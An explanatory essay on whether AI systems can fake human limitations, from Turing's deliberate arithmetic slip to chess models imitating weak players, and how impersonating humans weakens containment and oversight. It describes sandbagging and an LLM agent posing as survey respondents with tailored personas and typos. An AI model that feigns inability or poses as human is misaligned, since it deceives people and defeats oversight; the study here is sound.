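# Whether AI can convincingly fake human limitations, and what impersonation of humans means for safety

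## Passing as human and pretending to be limited

An AI system impersonates a human when it presents itself as one, or when the person or company running it presents it as one. The human may be invented, such as a fictitious user of a dating site, or a real person whose writing style the system copies. Impersonation can happen in text chats, phone calls, online surveys and social media accounts.

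For decades, programs could not pass as human because they could not hold a conversation. Now they can also fail by being too good at it. A chat partner that answers any question within a second, never misspells a word and can recite the periodic table does not seem human, so a system meant to pass as a person must hide some of its abilities. A *feigned limitation* is an error, a gap in knowledge or a delay that a system produces to seem less able, although it could do better. This matters for AI safety because much of the work of restricting and supervising AI systems assumes that people know when they are dealing with one.

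### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he thought too meaningless to discuss, with a game. An interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room, known only as X and Y, and must decide which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help, probably best by telling the truth. Saying that she is the woman helps little, since the man can say the same. Ideally, they answer by teleprinter so that their voices don't identify them. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as when the man played.

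Scholars disagree about what the swap leaves in place. Following the philosopher Susan Sterrett, Pantsar (2025) describes two versions in *Intelligence is not deception*. In the one now usually called the Turing test, a machine and a person both answer, the interrogator knows that one of them is a machine, and the person need only be themselves. In the other, the interrogator is still looking for a woman and does not know whether a machine is playing at all. Everyday impersonation looks more like the second version, because someone who gets a message from a stranger rarely asks whether the stranger is a program. A machine that fails against a suspicious interrogator may therefore do well against a person who suspects nothing.

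Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, identifies an earlier, restricted form of the game at the end of a 1948 report, and *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) discusses that version at length. It used chess, with a "paper machine" (a set of rules that a person works through by hand) on one side. Turing was satisfied with chess at that point. According to Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, the demand for open conversation came from critics, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that machines would never master language and dismissed chess as too bound by rules to prove anything.

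The modern vocabulary comes largely from the 1950 paper. The *interrogator* asks questions and judges, and a *witness* is the human or machine being judged. Turing forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. A machine's *win rate* is the share of three-party games in which the interrogator picks it as the human, so he was forecasting a win rate of at least 30%. That is well short of perfect imitation, since an interrogator who cannot tell the witnesses apart and guesses would produce a win rate of 50%. Language models have since passed tests of this kind.

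Pantsar objects to the whole design, arguing that intelligence has no obvious connection with deceiving anyone, and proposes instead to place a system in an existing community and see whether its members can identify it as a computer after enough dealings with it. The objection has force against the game as a measure of intelligence, but deception is worth keeping in a study of impersonation. Pantsar's alternative is, if anything, a closer model of real impersonation, because the community's members do not know that they are taking part in a test.

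### Mistakes on purpose

Turing noticed early in the paper that the game is lopsided. A man who tried to pass for a machine would fail at once because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. Turing also considers the objection that machines cannot make mistakes, which he takes to mean that the interrogator could set arithmetic problems and identify the machine by its "deadly accuracy". *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the equivalent for chess, where a machine could stand out by playing much better than a human would.

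Turing replies that a machine programmed for the game would not try to get the sums right. It would deliberately make mistakes chosen to confuse the interrogator. He adds that a mechanical fault would probably show itself in an unsuitable choice of mistake. An interrogator can learn from the kind of error as well as from its presence, and a program that put random wrong digits in its answers would look broken.

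His specimen dialogue, fourteen pages earlier, contains a suitable one. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After a pause of about 30 seconds comes the answer 105621. The true sum is 105721, and working the columns from the right shows where the difference arises:

- Units: 7 + 4 = 11. Write 1, carry 1.
- Tens: 5 + 6 + 1 = 12. Write 2, carry 1.
- Hundreds: 9 + 7 + 1 = 17. Write 7, carry 1. Anyone who forgets the carry from the tens gets 16 here, writes 6, and still carries 1.
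- Thousands and above: 4 + 0 + 1 = 5, then 3 + 7 = 10.

Forgetting one carry therefore gives exactly 105621, with every other digit correct. A program that instead changed the leading digit and printed 405721 would be off by 300,000, an error that people adding on paper hardly ever make.

Whether Turing intended the slip is a matter of interpretation, because he never comments on the wrong digit or says whether the answers come from a person or a machine. Fokker, in *The Chess Example in Turing's Mind Paper is Really about Ambiguity*, treats the slip as a hidden joke for the alert reader and observes that a person doing the sum is likely to go wrong at this point because there are so many carries. IEEE Spectrum's *Turing's Error* also calls the slip deliberate, arguing that a brilliant mathematician would hardly have left it there by accident. That argument is weaker than it looks, because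 brilliant mathematicians drop carries too, and such a human error fits an accidental slip by Turing about as well as a deliberate one. The later passage on deliberate mistakes makes intent the more likely reading but doesn't settle the question.

Fokker also reports Douglas Hofstadter's suggestion, in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, that the machine might do arithmetic the way people do and make a genuine mistake in carrying. The interrogator would see 105621 in either case, but a machine faking the error would have the correct sum, 105721, available, while Hofstadter's machine would have only the wrong one.

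In his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing separates errors of functioning, in which a fault makes a machine depart from its design, from errors of conclusion, in which the machine types something false. An ideal machine by definition cannot make errors of functioning, but it can still type a false statement such as 0 = 1. Turing also expects that a machine that learned to play the imitation game, somewhat as a child learns, would show human fallibility without special coaching, because learned processes never produce completely certain results.

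Gonçalves bases a reading of the whole test on that last point, arguing that Turing wanted fallibility to grow out of learning, had no interest in trickery, and would not have accepted a machine built specifically to pass. A 1951 lecture supports this reading. In it, Turing called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that it automatically produced a structure someone had planned in advance. The reading is plausible as an account of what he would have accepted as evidence of thinking, but the earlier passage still conflicts with it. Turing left a note asking the reader to reconcile the remark about fallibility with an earlier point of view, apparently the one about deliberate mistakes. The dispute matters more for the history than for impersonation, because an interrogator can misjudge a machine whether its errors were designed or learned.

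### Language models and the characters they play

Present AI systems came about roughly by learning from people. A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and predicts what comes next, one word or piece of a word at a time. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) describes it, to a first approximation, as "super-autocomplete" that adds a reasonable continuation at each step, where "reasonable" means what one might expect a person to write after seeing what people have written on billions of web pages. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are products built around such a model.

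Training usually has two stages, as *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) describes. In pre-training, the model learns only to predict text, which produces a *base model*. Post-training then turns it into an *instruction-tuned model*, which follows requests and behaves as an assistant. Developers show it many instructions paired with responses that fulfil them, and then typically pairs of responses in which one is better than the other.

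This difference affects how to interpret a mistake. Pre-training rewards plausible text, and plausible text includes wrong answers. A textbook may print a faulty solution to explain the fault, so a base model can continue a question with an error because an error fits there. Chan and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot assume a base model's wrong answer is a genuine attempt at the right one. It would also be odd to call such an answer a feigned limitation, because the model has only produced a likely continuation. The idea of feigning starts to apply once something gives the output a purpose, whether that is post-training, a user's instruction, or a goal the system is pursuing.

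Base models can produce text in the voice of almost any character, and post-training selects one of them. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examines how firmly post-training holds a model to that character. The researchers had three openly available models play roles from a list of 275, ranging from consultant to ghost, and recorded the models' internal activity. The activity varied most along a single direction, which tracked how close a role was to the default AI assistant. When the researchers shifted the activity slightly away from the assistant end, the models more readily took on other identities as their own. They conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to the assistant character.

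Most users have no access to a model's internals, but they can instead ask for a role with a *persona prompt*, which is a set of written instructions that give the model a character and a writing style to maintain. In the same experiments, the unaltered models showed some resistance to this. When given roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer, they typically accepted the role but still identified themselves as language models.

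### What counts as impersonation

A system that impersonates a human misrepresents what it is, and one that feigns limitation misrepresents what it can do. The two often occur together, as in Turing's sum, but each also occurs alone.

Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that some reports in 2014 called the first program to pass the Turing test, had the persona of a 13-year-old boy who spoke English as a second language. Judges attributed its bad grammar and ignorance to youth. The program impersonated a human but did not fake these limits, since it could do no better. IEEE Spectrum groups Goostman with Google Duplex, a voice assistant whose programmers wrote in "umms" by hand, and treats both as applications of Turing's idea that simple mistakes can make a machine seem human. Unlike Goostman's limits, Duplex's hesitations were feigned, because it had no need to hesitate. This is true whether or not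 the people on the line believed they were speaking to a human.

A system can feign limitation without impersonating a human. In *deliberate underperformance*, or sandbagging, it intentionally scores below its real ability on a capability test. The testers know they are testing a machine and are wrong only about how capable it is. Reason's *Don't Be Afraid of the Robot That Passes the Turing Test* credits the law professor Glenn Reynolds with the much-repeated remark that the robot to fear is the one that deliberately fails the test. The remark is sound up to a point, since a machine that fails on purpose has the ability the test measures and some reason to conceal it, so its score is no longer evidence. But a machine can also fail Turing's test on purpose by instantly multiplying two twenty-digit numbers and announcing that it is a computer. That failure is candid, so the fear is justified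 only when a machine fails by seeming less able than it is, for example by talking nonsense.

A system can also falsely claim to be human because it is sincerely confused about what it is. When Lu and colleagues pushed models away from the assistant character, the models became more likely to identify as other entities, though nobody had designed this to deceive users. Such claims still mislead the listener. To distinguish confusion from impersonation, we need to know whether the false claim serves some purpose of the operator or the system, and whether the same system answers truthfully when nothing depends on the answer. A single transcript often won't be enough to tell.

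People also make it easier for a program to pass as human by seeing a mind in it. ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, played a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what users typed and returning stock replies, and some people reacted to it as if it were a real therapist. Rapaport gives the example of a user who chatted with ELIZA while posing as Hamlet. Towards the end, the program happened to repeat an earlier comment in a new place, and the user replied, "How interesting! I never thought of that!", though the insight was the user's own. Writers on the subject call this tendency the ELIZA effect. Turing knew of it, and Gonçalves quotes his 1948 report, where he wrote that whether we find a thing intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing. The effect makes impersonation easier but doesn't depend on it, since a person may know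 that ELIZA is a program and confide in it anyway.

Some ordinary commercial practices are borderline cases under these definitions. Giving a customer-service bot a human name, such as Emma, is not enough to count as impersonation, since plenty of machines have human names and mislead nobody. If the chat window reads "Emma, virtual assistant", there is no impersonation. If it shows a photograph and says Emma is from the billing team, the operator is presenting the bot as a person, even if the bot never claims to be one. The case is harder to judge when customers have only a human name and a friendly tone to go on. The sensible test is then what an ordinary customer would conclude, and how the bot answers when asked whether it is human. If it says "yes, I'm a real person", it is clearly impersonating one.

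Typing delays in chatbots are older than language models. *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) connects them to the 30-second pause in Turing's dialogue and describes Julia, an early chatbot that paused as a typist would and left some errors in. When a bot claims to be human, such a delay is both impersonation and a feigned limitation. When a bot says plainly that it is an AI, the same delay is not impersonation. It is also not a feigned limitation in the full sense, because it is meant to set a comfortable pace, not to make anyone think less of the bot's ability. In the 1995 Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots, Philip Maymin's program used feigned slowness to hide its limited ability to converse. It typed so slowly that one judge could ask it only one or two questions, which left it fewer chances to go wrong.

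### From impersonation to weaker control

Two terms from AI safety complete the vocabulary. *Containment* is limiting what an AI system can reach or affect, including whom it can talk to. *Oversight* is people watching and checking a system and being able to correct or stop it. The worry that impersonation undermines both can be set out as an argument:

1. A capable system can reproduce the behaviour of a limited human.
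2. People, and the tools they use, often cannot tell the difference.
3. Some systems will pass as human, on instruction or unprompted.
4. Passing as human gives a system access or influence that a known machine would lack.
5. Containment and oversight partly depend on people knowing when they are dealing with a machine.

Therefore impersonation weakens containment and oversight.

How much impersonation weakens a safeguard depends on how far the safeguard relies on people recognizing the AI, hence the "partly" in premise 5. A rule that staff must refuse unusual requests from an AI system fails when such a request seems to come from a colleague, but a computer with no network connection stays disconnected whether or not anyone is fooled.

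One objection to premise 4 is that people may already trust known machines too much. Rapaport points to the AI-written summaries that now often appear at the top of Google's search results, which many people accept at face value, as they would a knowledgeable person's reply. If people give that much trust to a machine they know is a machine, a false human identity adds little. The objection is strongest for simple questions and answers, and weaker where, by rule or habit, only people are allowed, as when a survey pays human respondents or a help desk resets an employee's password.

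A company can make premise 3 true just by writing a persona prompt, so the premise doesn't require a system with plans of its own. An unprompted lie to a supervisor would be a more alarming example.

Whether premise 2 is true depends on who is judging. Rapaport borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing, and argues that systems that satisfy a credulous judge still fail with skeptical experts. Most people are usually having a friendly conversation. A reliable detection tool would make the premise false even then, because people would no longer have to rely on their own judgment.

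Premise 1 extends Turing's reply well beyond arithmetic, the case he gave it for. In arithmetic, a programmer knows the right answer and can list the ways people get it wrong, so dropping one carry is enough to produce a believable mistake. Conversation also reveals what a person remembers and how long they take to think, and no one has a complete list of the ways people fall short in conversation.

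## Whether greater ability includes the ability to imitate lesser ability

Anyone who can do a thing well can presumably also do it badly. A concert pianist can hit wrong notes. If this holds in general, premise 1 comes almost free, since an AI system that overtakes people at some task could then also pass for a person who does it worse. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The system can find the right answer.
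2. It can also predict the answer that a particular kind of person would give, including which mistakes such people make and how often.
3. Nothing stops it from giving the predicted answer in place of the right one.

Therefore the system can answer as such a person would.

Successful imitation depends mostly on step 2, which does not follow from step 1. Perfect English is little help to a native speaker who wants to pass, in writing, as a Finn learning English. Finnish has no articles, so Finnish learners tend to leave out "the" and "a". An impostor who doesn't know this may get verb endings wrong on purpose but still use every article correctly, and a Finnish reader could well notice. The pianist has the same problem. Hitting wrong notes is easy, but a piano teacher could probably tell them from a second-year pupil's.

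Premise 1, on the other hand, requires more than the conclusion needs. To pass as a given person, a system needs only enough ability to be right wherever that person would be right, plus knowledge of where the person would go wrong. Hofstadter's imagined machine has no extra ability, but it still types the wrong sum, 105621, because it adds the way people do and drops a carry.

### Weakened engines and human-like engines

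Chess is a good place to separate the ability to play well from the ability to imitate weaker players. Computers have outplayed the best humans since about 2005. The website Lichess keeps records of an enormous number of games between people, along with ratings of the players' strength (the average is about 1500).

The usual way to make a chess program beatable is to limit how many moves ahead it searches. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested whether this also makes it play like a weaker human. They took positions from real games and checked how often a program chose the move the human had played. They used nine test sets of roughly 500,000 positions each, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900.

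The first test used 15 versions of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, each limited to a different search depth. These matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Every version, even those that played weakly, matched strong players better than weak ones. The strongest version was the best predictor even of fairly weak players. Limiting the search makes Stockfish play worse, but in ways that have little in common with how weaker human players play worse.

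Leela, an engine that learns by playing against itself, gave a similar result. Its weaker versions come from stopping the training early. The best version matched 46% of moves, but no version clearly fitted players of one strength better than players of other strengths.

The experiment did not include an engine that plays well but occasionally blunders at random. The closest were the earliest Leela versions, whose play is still nearly random, and they did worst of all. This is expected, since most positions offer dozens of legal moves, and many of the bad ones would never occur to a person. A human blunder usually has a reason, such as the player seeing a capture and forgetting what the capturing piece was guarding.

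The researchers then built Maia, a set of nine neural networks. Each learned from 12 million games between people in one rating band, and its task was to predict the human's next move, whether good or bad. The table shows which players each program matched best, and how well. (Leela's version numbers are internal ratings and don't correspond to Lichess ratings.)

| Program | Rating of the players it matched best | Moves matched |
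|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela 1000 | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela 2200 | 1100 | 37.1% |
| Leela 3200 | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

Every Maia network predicted human moves more accurately than every Stockfish and Leela version for players rated 1100 to 1900, and each was most accurate for players rated close to those it had learned from. Maia was also better at predicting large mistakes. Letting Maia search ahead, which normally makes an engine stronger, lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

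Later models improved on these rates. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes the players' ratings as an input and was trained on 169 million games. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) compared several generations on the same 884,049 positions. Maia matched 51.6% of moves, Maia-2 52.0%, Allie 55.9% and their own Maia-3 57.1%, with the largest gains on stronger players. In *Otter*, Kumar S (2026) reports 55.23% on a different set of slower games, with a peak of 57.38% for players rated 1900 to 1999.

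A rate of 57% is better than it may sound, because no one could reach 100%. Two players of the same rating often choose different moves in the same position, and the same player might choose differently tomorrow. To pass as human, a program only needs to make moves that some player of that rating could well have made. The rate can also overstate how human a program seems, because one bizarre move in a game hardly lowers the rate but might be enough to reveal that the player is a program.

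People also differ from engines in how long they think and when they give up. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, which predicts both. Its predicted thinking times correlated with the real ones at 0.697, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship, though they tended to be too short. It resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human had resigned and in 0.1% of those where the human had played on.

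Most of these models never learned how people play when their time is nearly gone, because their developers left those moves out of the training data as too noisy. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, kept those moves and compared a model that had the clock as an input with an otherwise identical model that did not. With less than 5% of their time left, people blundered on 11.6% of moves, the model with the clock on 11.4%, and the model without it on 9.5%. When the researchers gave the first model a false clock reading with plenty of time left, its blunder rate on the same positions dropped to 9.0%. People in this kind of time trouble took 1.2 seconds per move on average. The model with the clock predicted 1.3 seconds and the model without it predicted 3.1, which would look oddly slow in a time scramble. The clock input improved move-matching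 most for strong players. In severe time trouble, it added 2.66 points for players rated 2100 to 2500 and 1.93 for those rated 1200 to 1500.

Allie's games against people show that ability matters as well, because a program that only imitates human moves can't pass as a grandmaster if it can't find the moves a grandmaster would. Zhang and colleagues had several versions of Allie and Maia play 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. Without searching ahead, Allie matched most players reasonably well but played at a level of only about 2136 against opponents rated 2500. A version that searched longer in positions where a human would think longer reached 2528. Averaged over all strengths, that version's level differed from its opponents' by 49 rating points, a gap at which the stronger side scores about 57%.

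None of this shows that people would mistake these programs for human opponents. Allie's opponents knew they were playing a bot. Some said it felt human, while others complained that it blundered late in the game or thought too long when only one move was reasonable. Dziwniel and Lu compared their model with recorded games and did not test whether human judges could tell the difference. The chess research does show that a strong program imitates people poorly without knowledge of human error, and that a program can acquire this knowledge from a large enough record of human play.

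### What a model set to play badly still represents

Turing's machine had the right sum available when it typed the wrong one on purpose, while Hofstadter's would not have had it. Researchers can look inside Maia-2's network and see which of the two it more closely resembles.

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting and finds the best move at higher ones. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to detect whether a given chess concept, such as a threat to a particular piece, was present on the board. The probes were about 96% accurate across 172 concepts, and their accuracy hardly changed between the novice and expert settings. The network still represented the threat when it played as a novice, but it played a move that didn't address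 it.

Next the researchers retrained only the last layer, which turns the model's internal activity into a choice of move. In the lowest rating band, the share of positions where the model found the best move rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. A last layer trained only on activity at the highest setting still reached 80.0% when they applied it to the lowest band. The earlier layers therefore already contained most of the information needed to choose the better move, even in the lowest band.

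These results don't show that the network has an expert's full ability at its novice setting. The researchers trained a separate last layer for each concept, and a layer trained on one concept generally did worse than the original on positions that depended on another. They also chose positions that the network solves at some skill setting. And *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that Maia-3 uses deeper layers at higher skill settings, so its strong play may involve computation that its weak play doesn't use. Still, for tactics visible on the board, Maia-2 looks more like Turing's machine than Hofstadter's.

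Jiao and colleagues do not extend the result to language models or treat weak play as deliberate concealment. If the result did carry over, an interrogator could look for signs of hidden ability, because a system that still represents what it pretends not to know might reveal that knowledge elsewhere. For example, it might lose its queen and then explain the oversight better than a weak player could.

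### French's questions

Chess players leave millions of recorded decisions, and an engine can grade every one. Much of what comes up in conversation has no such record. The cognitive scientist Robert French based an argument on this kind of knowledge long before language models existed. French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, agrees with Turing that a machine that passed the test would be intelligent, but holds that only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass. The steps are:

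1. Below the level of conscious thought, people have a network of associations between concepts, some strong and some weak, which affects how they answer even simple questions. French calls questions that reveal this network *subcognitive*.
2. People build the network over a lifetime, with a human body and in a particular culture.
3. No computer has lived such a life or will do so in the foreseeable future.
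4. Programmers can't write the associations in by hand, because there are far too many and no theory says how strong each should be.
5. The interrogator can poll people from the same culture beforehand, put the same questions to both witnesses, and see whose answers are closer to the poll.
6. A rule against subcognitive questions would not help, because ordinary questions draw on the same associations.

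Therefore enough questions will always expose the machine.

French's first example uses reaction times. People recognize "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread" than if they have just seen "dog". The interrogator measures such times in a group of people the day before the test, then repeats the task with the two witnesses.

The second example uses invented words that appear in no dictionary. Witnesses rate, from 0 to 10, how plausible "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a new breakfast cereal, and as the name of air-filled bags that people strap to their feet to walk on water. They also rate "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear and as the surname of a glamorous film star. Most people find Flugblogs a dreadful name for a cereal, according to French because it evokes "ugh", "blob" and "bog". Flugly makes a good name for a teddy bear because "snugly" and "cuddly" outweigh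 "ugly".

If someone objects that made-up words are unfair, the interrogator can use everyday ones and ask for ratings of dry leaves as hiding places, purses as weapons, or grand pianos as wheelbarrows. French would give dry leaves about a 4 because children hide in piles of them, though no definition of "dry leaves" includes this.

Step 4 has held up least well, because a machine can learn human associations from what people write. The step considers only two other ways to get them, living a human life or having a programmer type them in. Dictionaries may not mention hiding in leaves, but stories about autumn do. French also argues that a machine would need to link the steps of baking a cake in the order in which people experience them, and recipes list the steps in that order.

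*Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (Turney, 2001) made this reply early on. Turney's program searched some 350 million web pages for words that occur together. It counted two words as associated if they appeared together more often than their separate frequencies would predict by chance. A rejoinder, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, reports that the program failed even on simple questions of this kind because it ignored context and how the words in a question relate to each other. Raw counts might link "purse" with "weapon" because both words appear in reports of muggings, but that is little evidence of how well a purse would serve as a weapon.

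Language models are much less open to this criticism, since they predict each word from all the text before it. They also don't need to have seen "Flugly" before, because they process text in pieces, and a piece such as "ly", or a resemblance to "ugly", carries associations from other words. So there is no longer a reason in principle why a machine without a human life must fail French's questions. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model does fail them, and the dispute over Turney's word counts doesn't settle it.

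French's polling procedure can also favor a model over a real person, because the interrogator picks the witness whose ratings are closer to the average of the people polled, and individual people differ from that average. Over many questions, the interrogator will mistake the model for the human whenever the model's ratings typically miss the average by less than a person's do. For example, if people typically differ from the average by about 2 points on the ten-point scale, a model that is typically off by 1 point will be judged the human.

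A cleverer interrogator would be suspicious of a witness whose answers were all typical. To convince that interrogator, a machine would have to give unusual answers that are consistent with each other, as one person's are. Someone who was once bitten by a dog, for example, will give unusual ratings to everything involving dogs. This test is harder than French's, and a machine couldn't pass it using only a record of the average person's answers.

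In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), French argues that typed answers can reveal even physical differences between the witnesses. In an example from his 1990 paper, a being just like us but with eyes on its knees would have different associations with crawling, long trousers and crowded hallways, and a good interrogator could find this out. But an interrogator using the same method would also mistake people with unusual bodies or lives, such as someone blind from birth, for machines. French limits the problem by assuming that everyone involved comes from the same culture. Online, the interrogator rarely knows what sort of life a stranger has had, and the impersonator can choose which life to claim. Eugene Goostman's developers took advantage of this by giving it the persona of a boy answering in his second language.

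### Predicting people and imitating them

In pre-training, a language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. The training procedure penalizes it by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. Suppose that Turing's sum appeared thousands of times in the training text, worked by different people, and that 90% wrote 105721, 6% forgot the carry and wrote 105621, and the rest made scattered slips (these percentages are invented). The average penalty is lowest for a model that matches these frequencies, giving 105721 a probability of 0.90 and 105621 a probability of 0.06. A perfect calculator that put all its probability on the right answer would receive an infinite penalty whenever the text contained a wrong one, because it gave that answer a probability of zero.

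Training therefore rewards a model for learning the correct sum, the usual mistake, and how often each appears, because it needs all three to predict these pages well. If it then generates text by sampling from its predicted probabilities, it will drop the carry about six times in a hundred.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting what people write can take more intelligence than writing it. One example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer picks 53 and 61, multiplies them, and writes 3233, 53, 61. Someone who sees only 3233 must factor it to predict the rest. Factoring is harder than multiplying, and for very large primes no known ordinary method is practical. Similarly, a scientist reports a result after running the experiment, while a predictor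 would have to work it out beforehand.

People make mistakes without trying to, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make requires knowing that person well. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who guesses the errors that the person she is playing would make. Her correct guesses don't show that she is as error-prone as that person.

One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected to the claim that a language model's task is harder than being a human. The commenter argued that human brains also make predictions, about their next sensory input, and that doing this perfectly would be about as hard as predicting all text perfectly. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a related point, that people are predictors in the same sense as language models. Yudkowsky answered that his essay was aimed at a narrower belief,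 that a system trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. Other commenters accepted his narrower claim but thought the essay's title went beyond it. The training task is prediction, but we can't infer from this what kind of process a model uses to predict.

A second reply, which matters more for impersonation, is that what a model learns can differ greatly from what its training task rewards. One commenter noted that the models of the time made many mistakes that the writers of their training text would never have made, and an interrogator looks for such mistakes. Another described an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. In training, a model continues text written by people, but when it writes at length it continues its own text, so each small oddity takes it further from anything a person wrote. In the commenter's example, ChatGPT was analysing a chess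 game and wrote that a queen had been captured when it hadn't, carried on as if this were true, and ended in nonsense. Others replied that people also make such slips and go back to correct them, and that a model could do the same. Models have improved a great deal since, but the argument still gives a reason to expect a short impersonation to be more convincing than a long one.

Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that, as far as they knew, nobody had trained specifically to play chess. It matched 53.7% of human moves, more than Maia's 51.6%. General training on text, which includes records of chess games, had taught it to predict people's moves better than the original specialist networks could. Chess may make the method look more effective than it is elsewhere, though, because a game record contains every move, including the bad ones. Writers usually correct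 their mistakes before they publish, so text preserves some kinds of human error much better than others.

### What assistant training does to human error

By 2024, one reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay thought that the question of a model trained only to predict human text had become academic, because developers were adding so much other training. This other training matters a good deal for impersonation, since much of it works against human error. A base model that drops the carry in Turing's sum six times in a hundred is predicting well, but the same behavior is a fault in an assistant. When developers train a model on pairs of better and worse responses, the correct sum is nearly always marked as better, so the probability the model had given to 105621 shifts to the correct answer, 105721.

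This might erase the model's knowledge of how people go wrong, but it seems more likely that it only stops the model from showing it, at least for common errors. An assistant that helps pupils with arithmetic has to recognize a dropped carry to explain it, so developers have a reason to keep the knowledge. Lu and colleagues also found that post-training ties a model only loosely to its assistant character, which suggests that much of what lies outside that character survives. If so, a persona prompt could bring some of the errors back.

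An experiment on how models weigh evidence is consistent with this view but does not prove it. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had language models act as the court in criminal trials from the records of the Old Bailey in London. The models received the evidence in three rounds and, after each, estimated how likely the defendant was to be guilty. Without further instructions, the larger models roughly followed Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. People often depart from the rule in systematic ways.

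The researchers then put equations for these departures into the prompt. One, from the economist David Grether, raises the two ingredients of Bayes' rule to powers:

odds of guilt after the evidence = (strength of the evidence)^β × (odds of guilt before)^α

When α and β both equal 1, this is Bayes' rule. Suppose guilt and innocence start out equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1, and a piece of testimony is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty. Bayes' rule then gives odds of 4 to 1 for guilt, or a probability of 80%. Someone who gives too little weight to evidence might have a β of 0.5, which gives odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. An α below 1 describes someone who gives too little weight to the initial odds of guilt.

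Large models could approximately follow such equations from the prompt alone, but small models mostly could not. Additional training on the equations reduced the small models' errors by 26.5% on settings they had not been trained on. The main comparison was between large and small models, not between base models and assistants, so it can't show that assistant training caused the near-Bayesian default. The target was also an equation rather than actual jurors' verdicts.

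The result bears on both parts of the argument. The knowledge of human error came from psychologists and economists who had measured it and written it down, much as a programmer might tell Turing's machine which carry to drop. Using that knowledge took ability, and the more capable models were better at making the kinds of errors the researchers had specified.

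## How well AI systems copy particular human limits

Some pupils subtract by taking the smaller digit in each column from the larger one, even when the smaller digit is on top. They would answer 26 for 52 − 38 and 34 for 71 − 45, but they would get 68 − 35 right because it needs no borrowing. An AI system posing as such a pupil has to give all three answers. It would look odd if it wrote 26 for the first problem and then borrowed correctly in the second, even though a pupil could have given either answer on its own.

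To copy a human limit faithfully, an AI system has to make the same kinds of errors as people, make them as often, and combine them as a single person would. Researchers can test the first two by comparing the system's errors with those of a crowd, but testing the third requires many answers from the same individual.

### Typing errors and personas

Typing errors were among the first human limits that chatbot developers copied on purpose. Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist won the first Loebner Prize, in 1991, partly because it imitated human typing errors, and The Economist titled its article about the contest "Artificial Stupidity". Misspellings are easy to add, but a few random ones are not enough to make fluent, well-informed prose pass as a person's. The chatbot Eugene Goostman posed as a boy writing in his second language, which excused nearly all its errors.

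Language models can fit the errors to the persona. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) did this with an *agent*, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by itself. The agent used OpenAI's o4-mini to fill in online surveys. Before each survey, it created a random American persona, choosing age, gender, race, education, income, party and home state with probabilities based on census estimates. It also kept a record of its earlier answers. In a prompt of about 500 words, Westwood told the model to answer as this person, write in keeping with the person's education, and imitate realistic human limitations, but not how to answer any particular question. Westwood ran each main experiment 300 times, with a new persona each time.

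The least-educated personas misspelled words more than three times as often as college-educated ones. One of them wanted to fight climate change "so kids dont get sick from polution", while a postgraduate persona called for strict regulations to protect public health. Personas with more education also used longer words (a correlation of 0.50) and, less reliably, correct capitals (0.23). These differences all go in the expected direction, but Westwood had no matching answers from real people, so the paper can't show whether they are the right size or exaggerated.

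The agent can also type one key at a time, with typos and corrections, and move the mouse much as a person would. Westwood bypassed this simulation to collect answers faster, so the main results cover only the agent's answers.

### Gaps in knowledge

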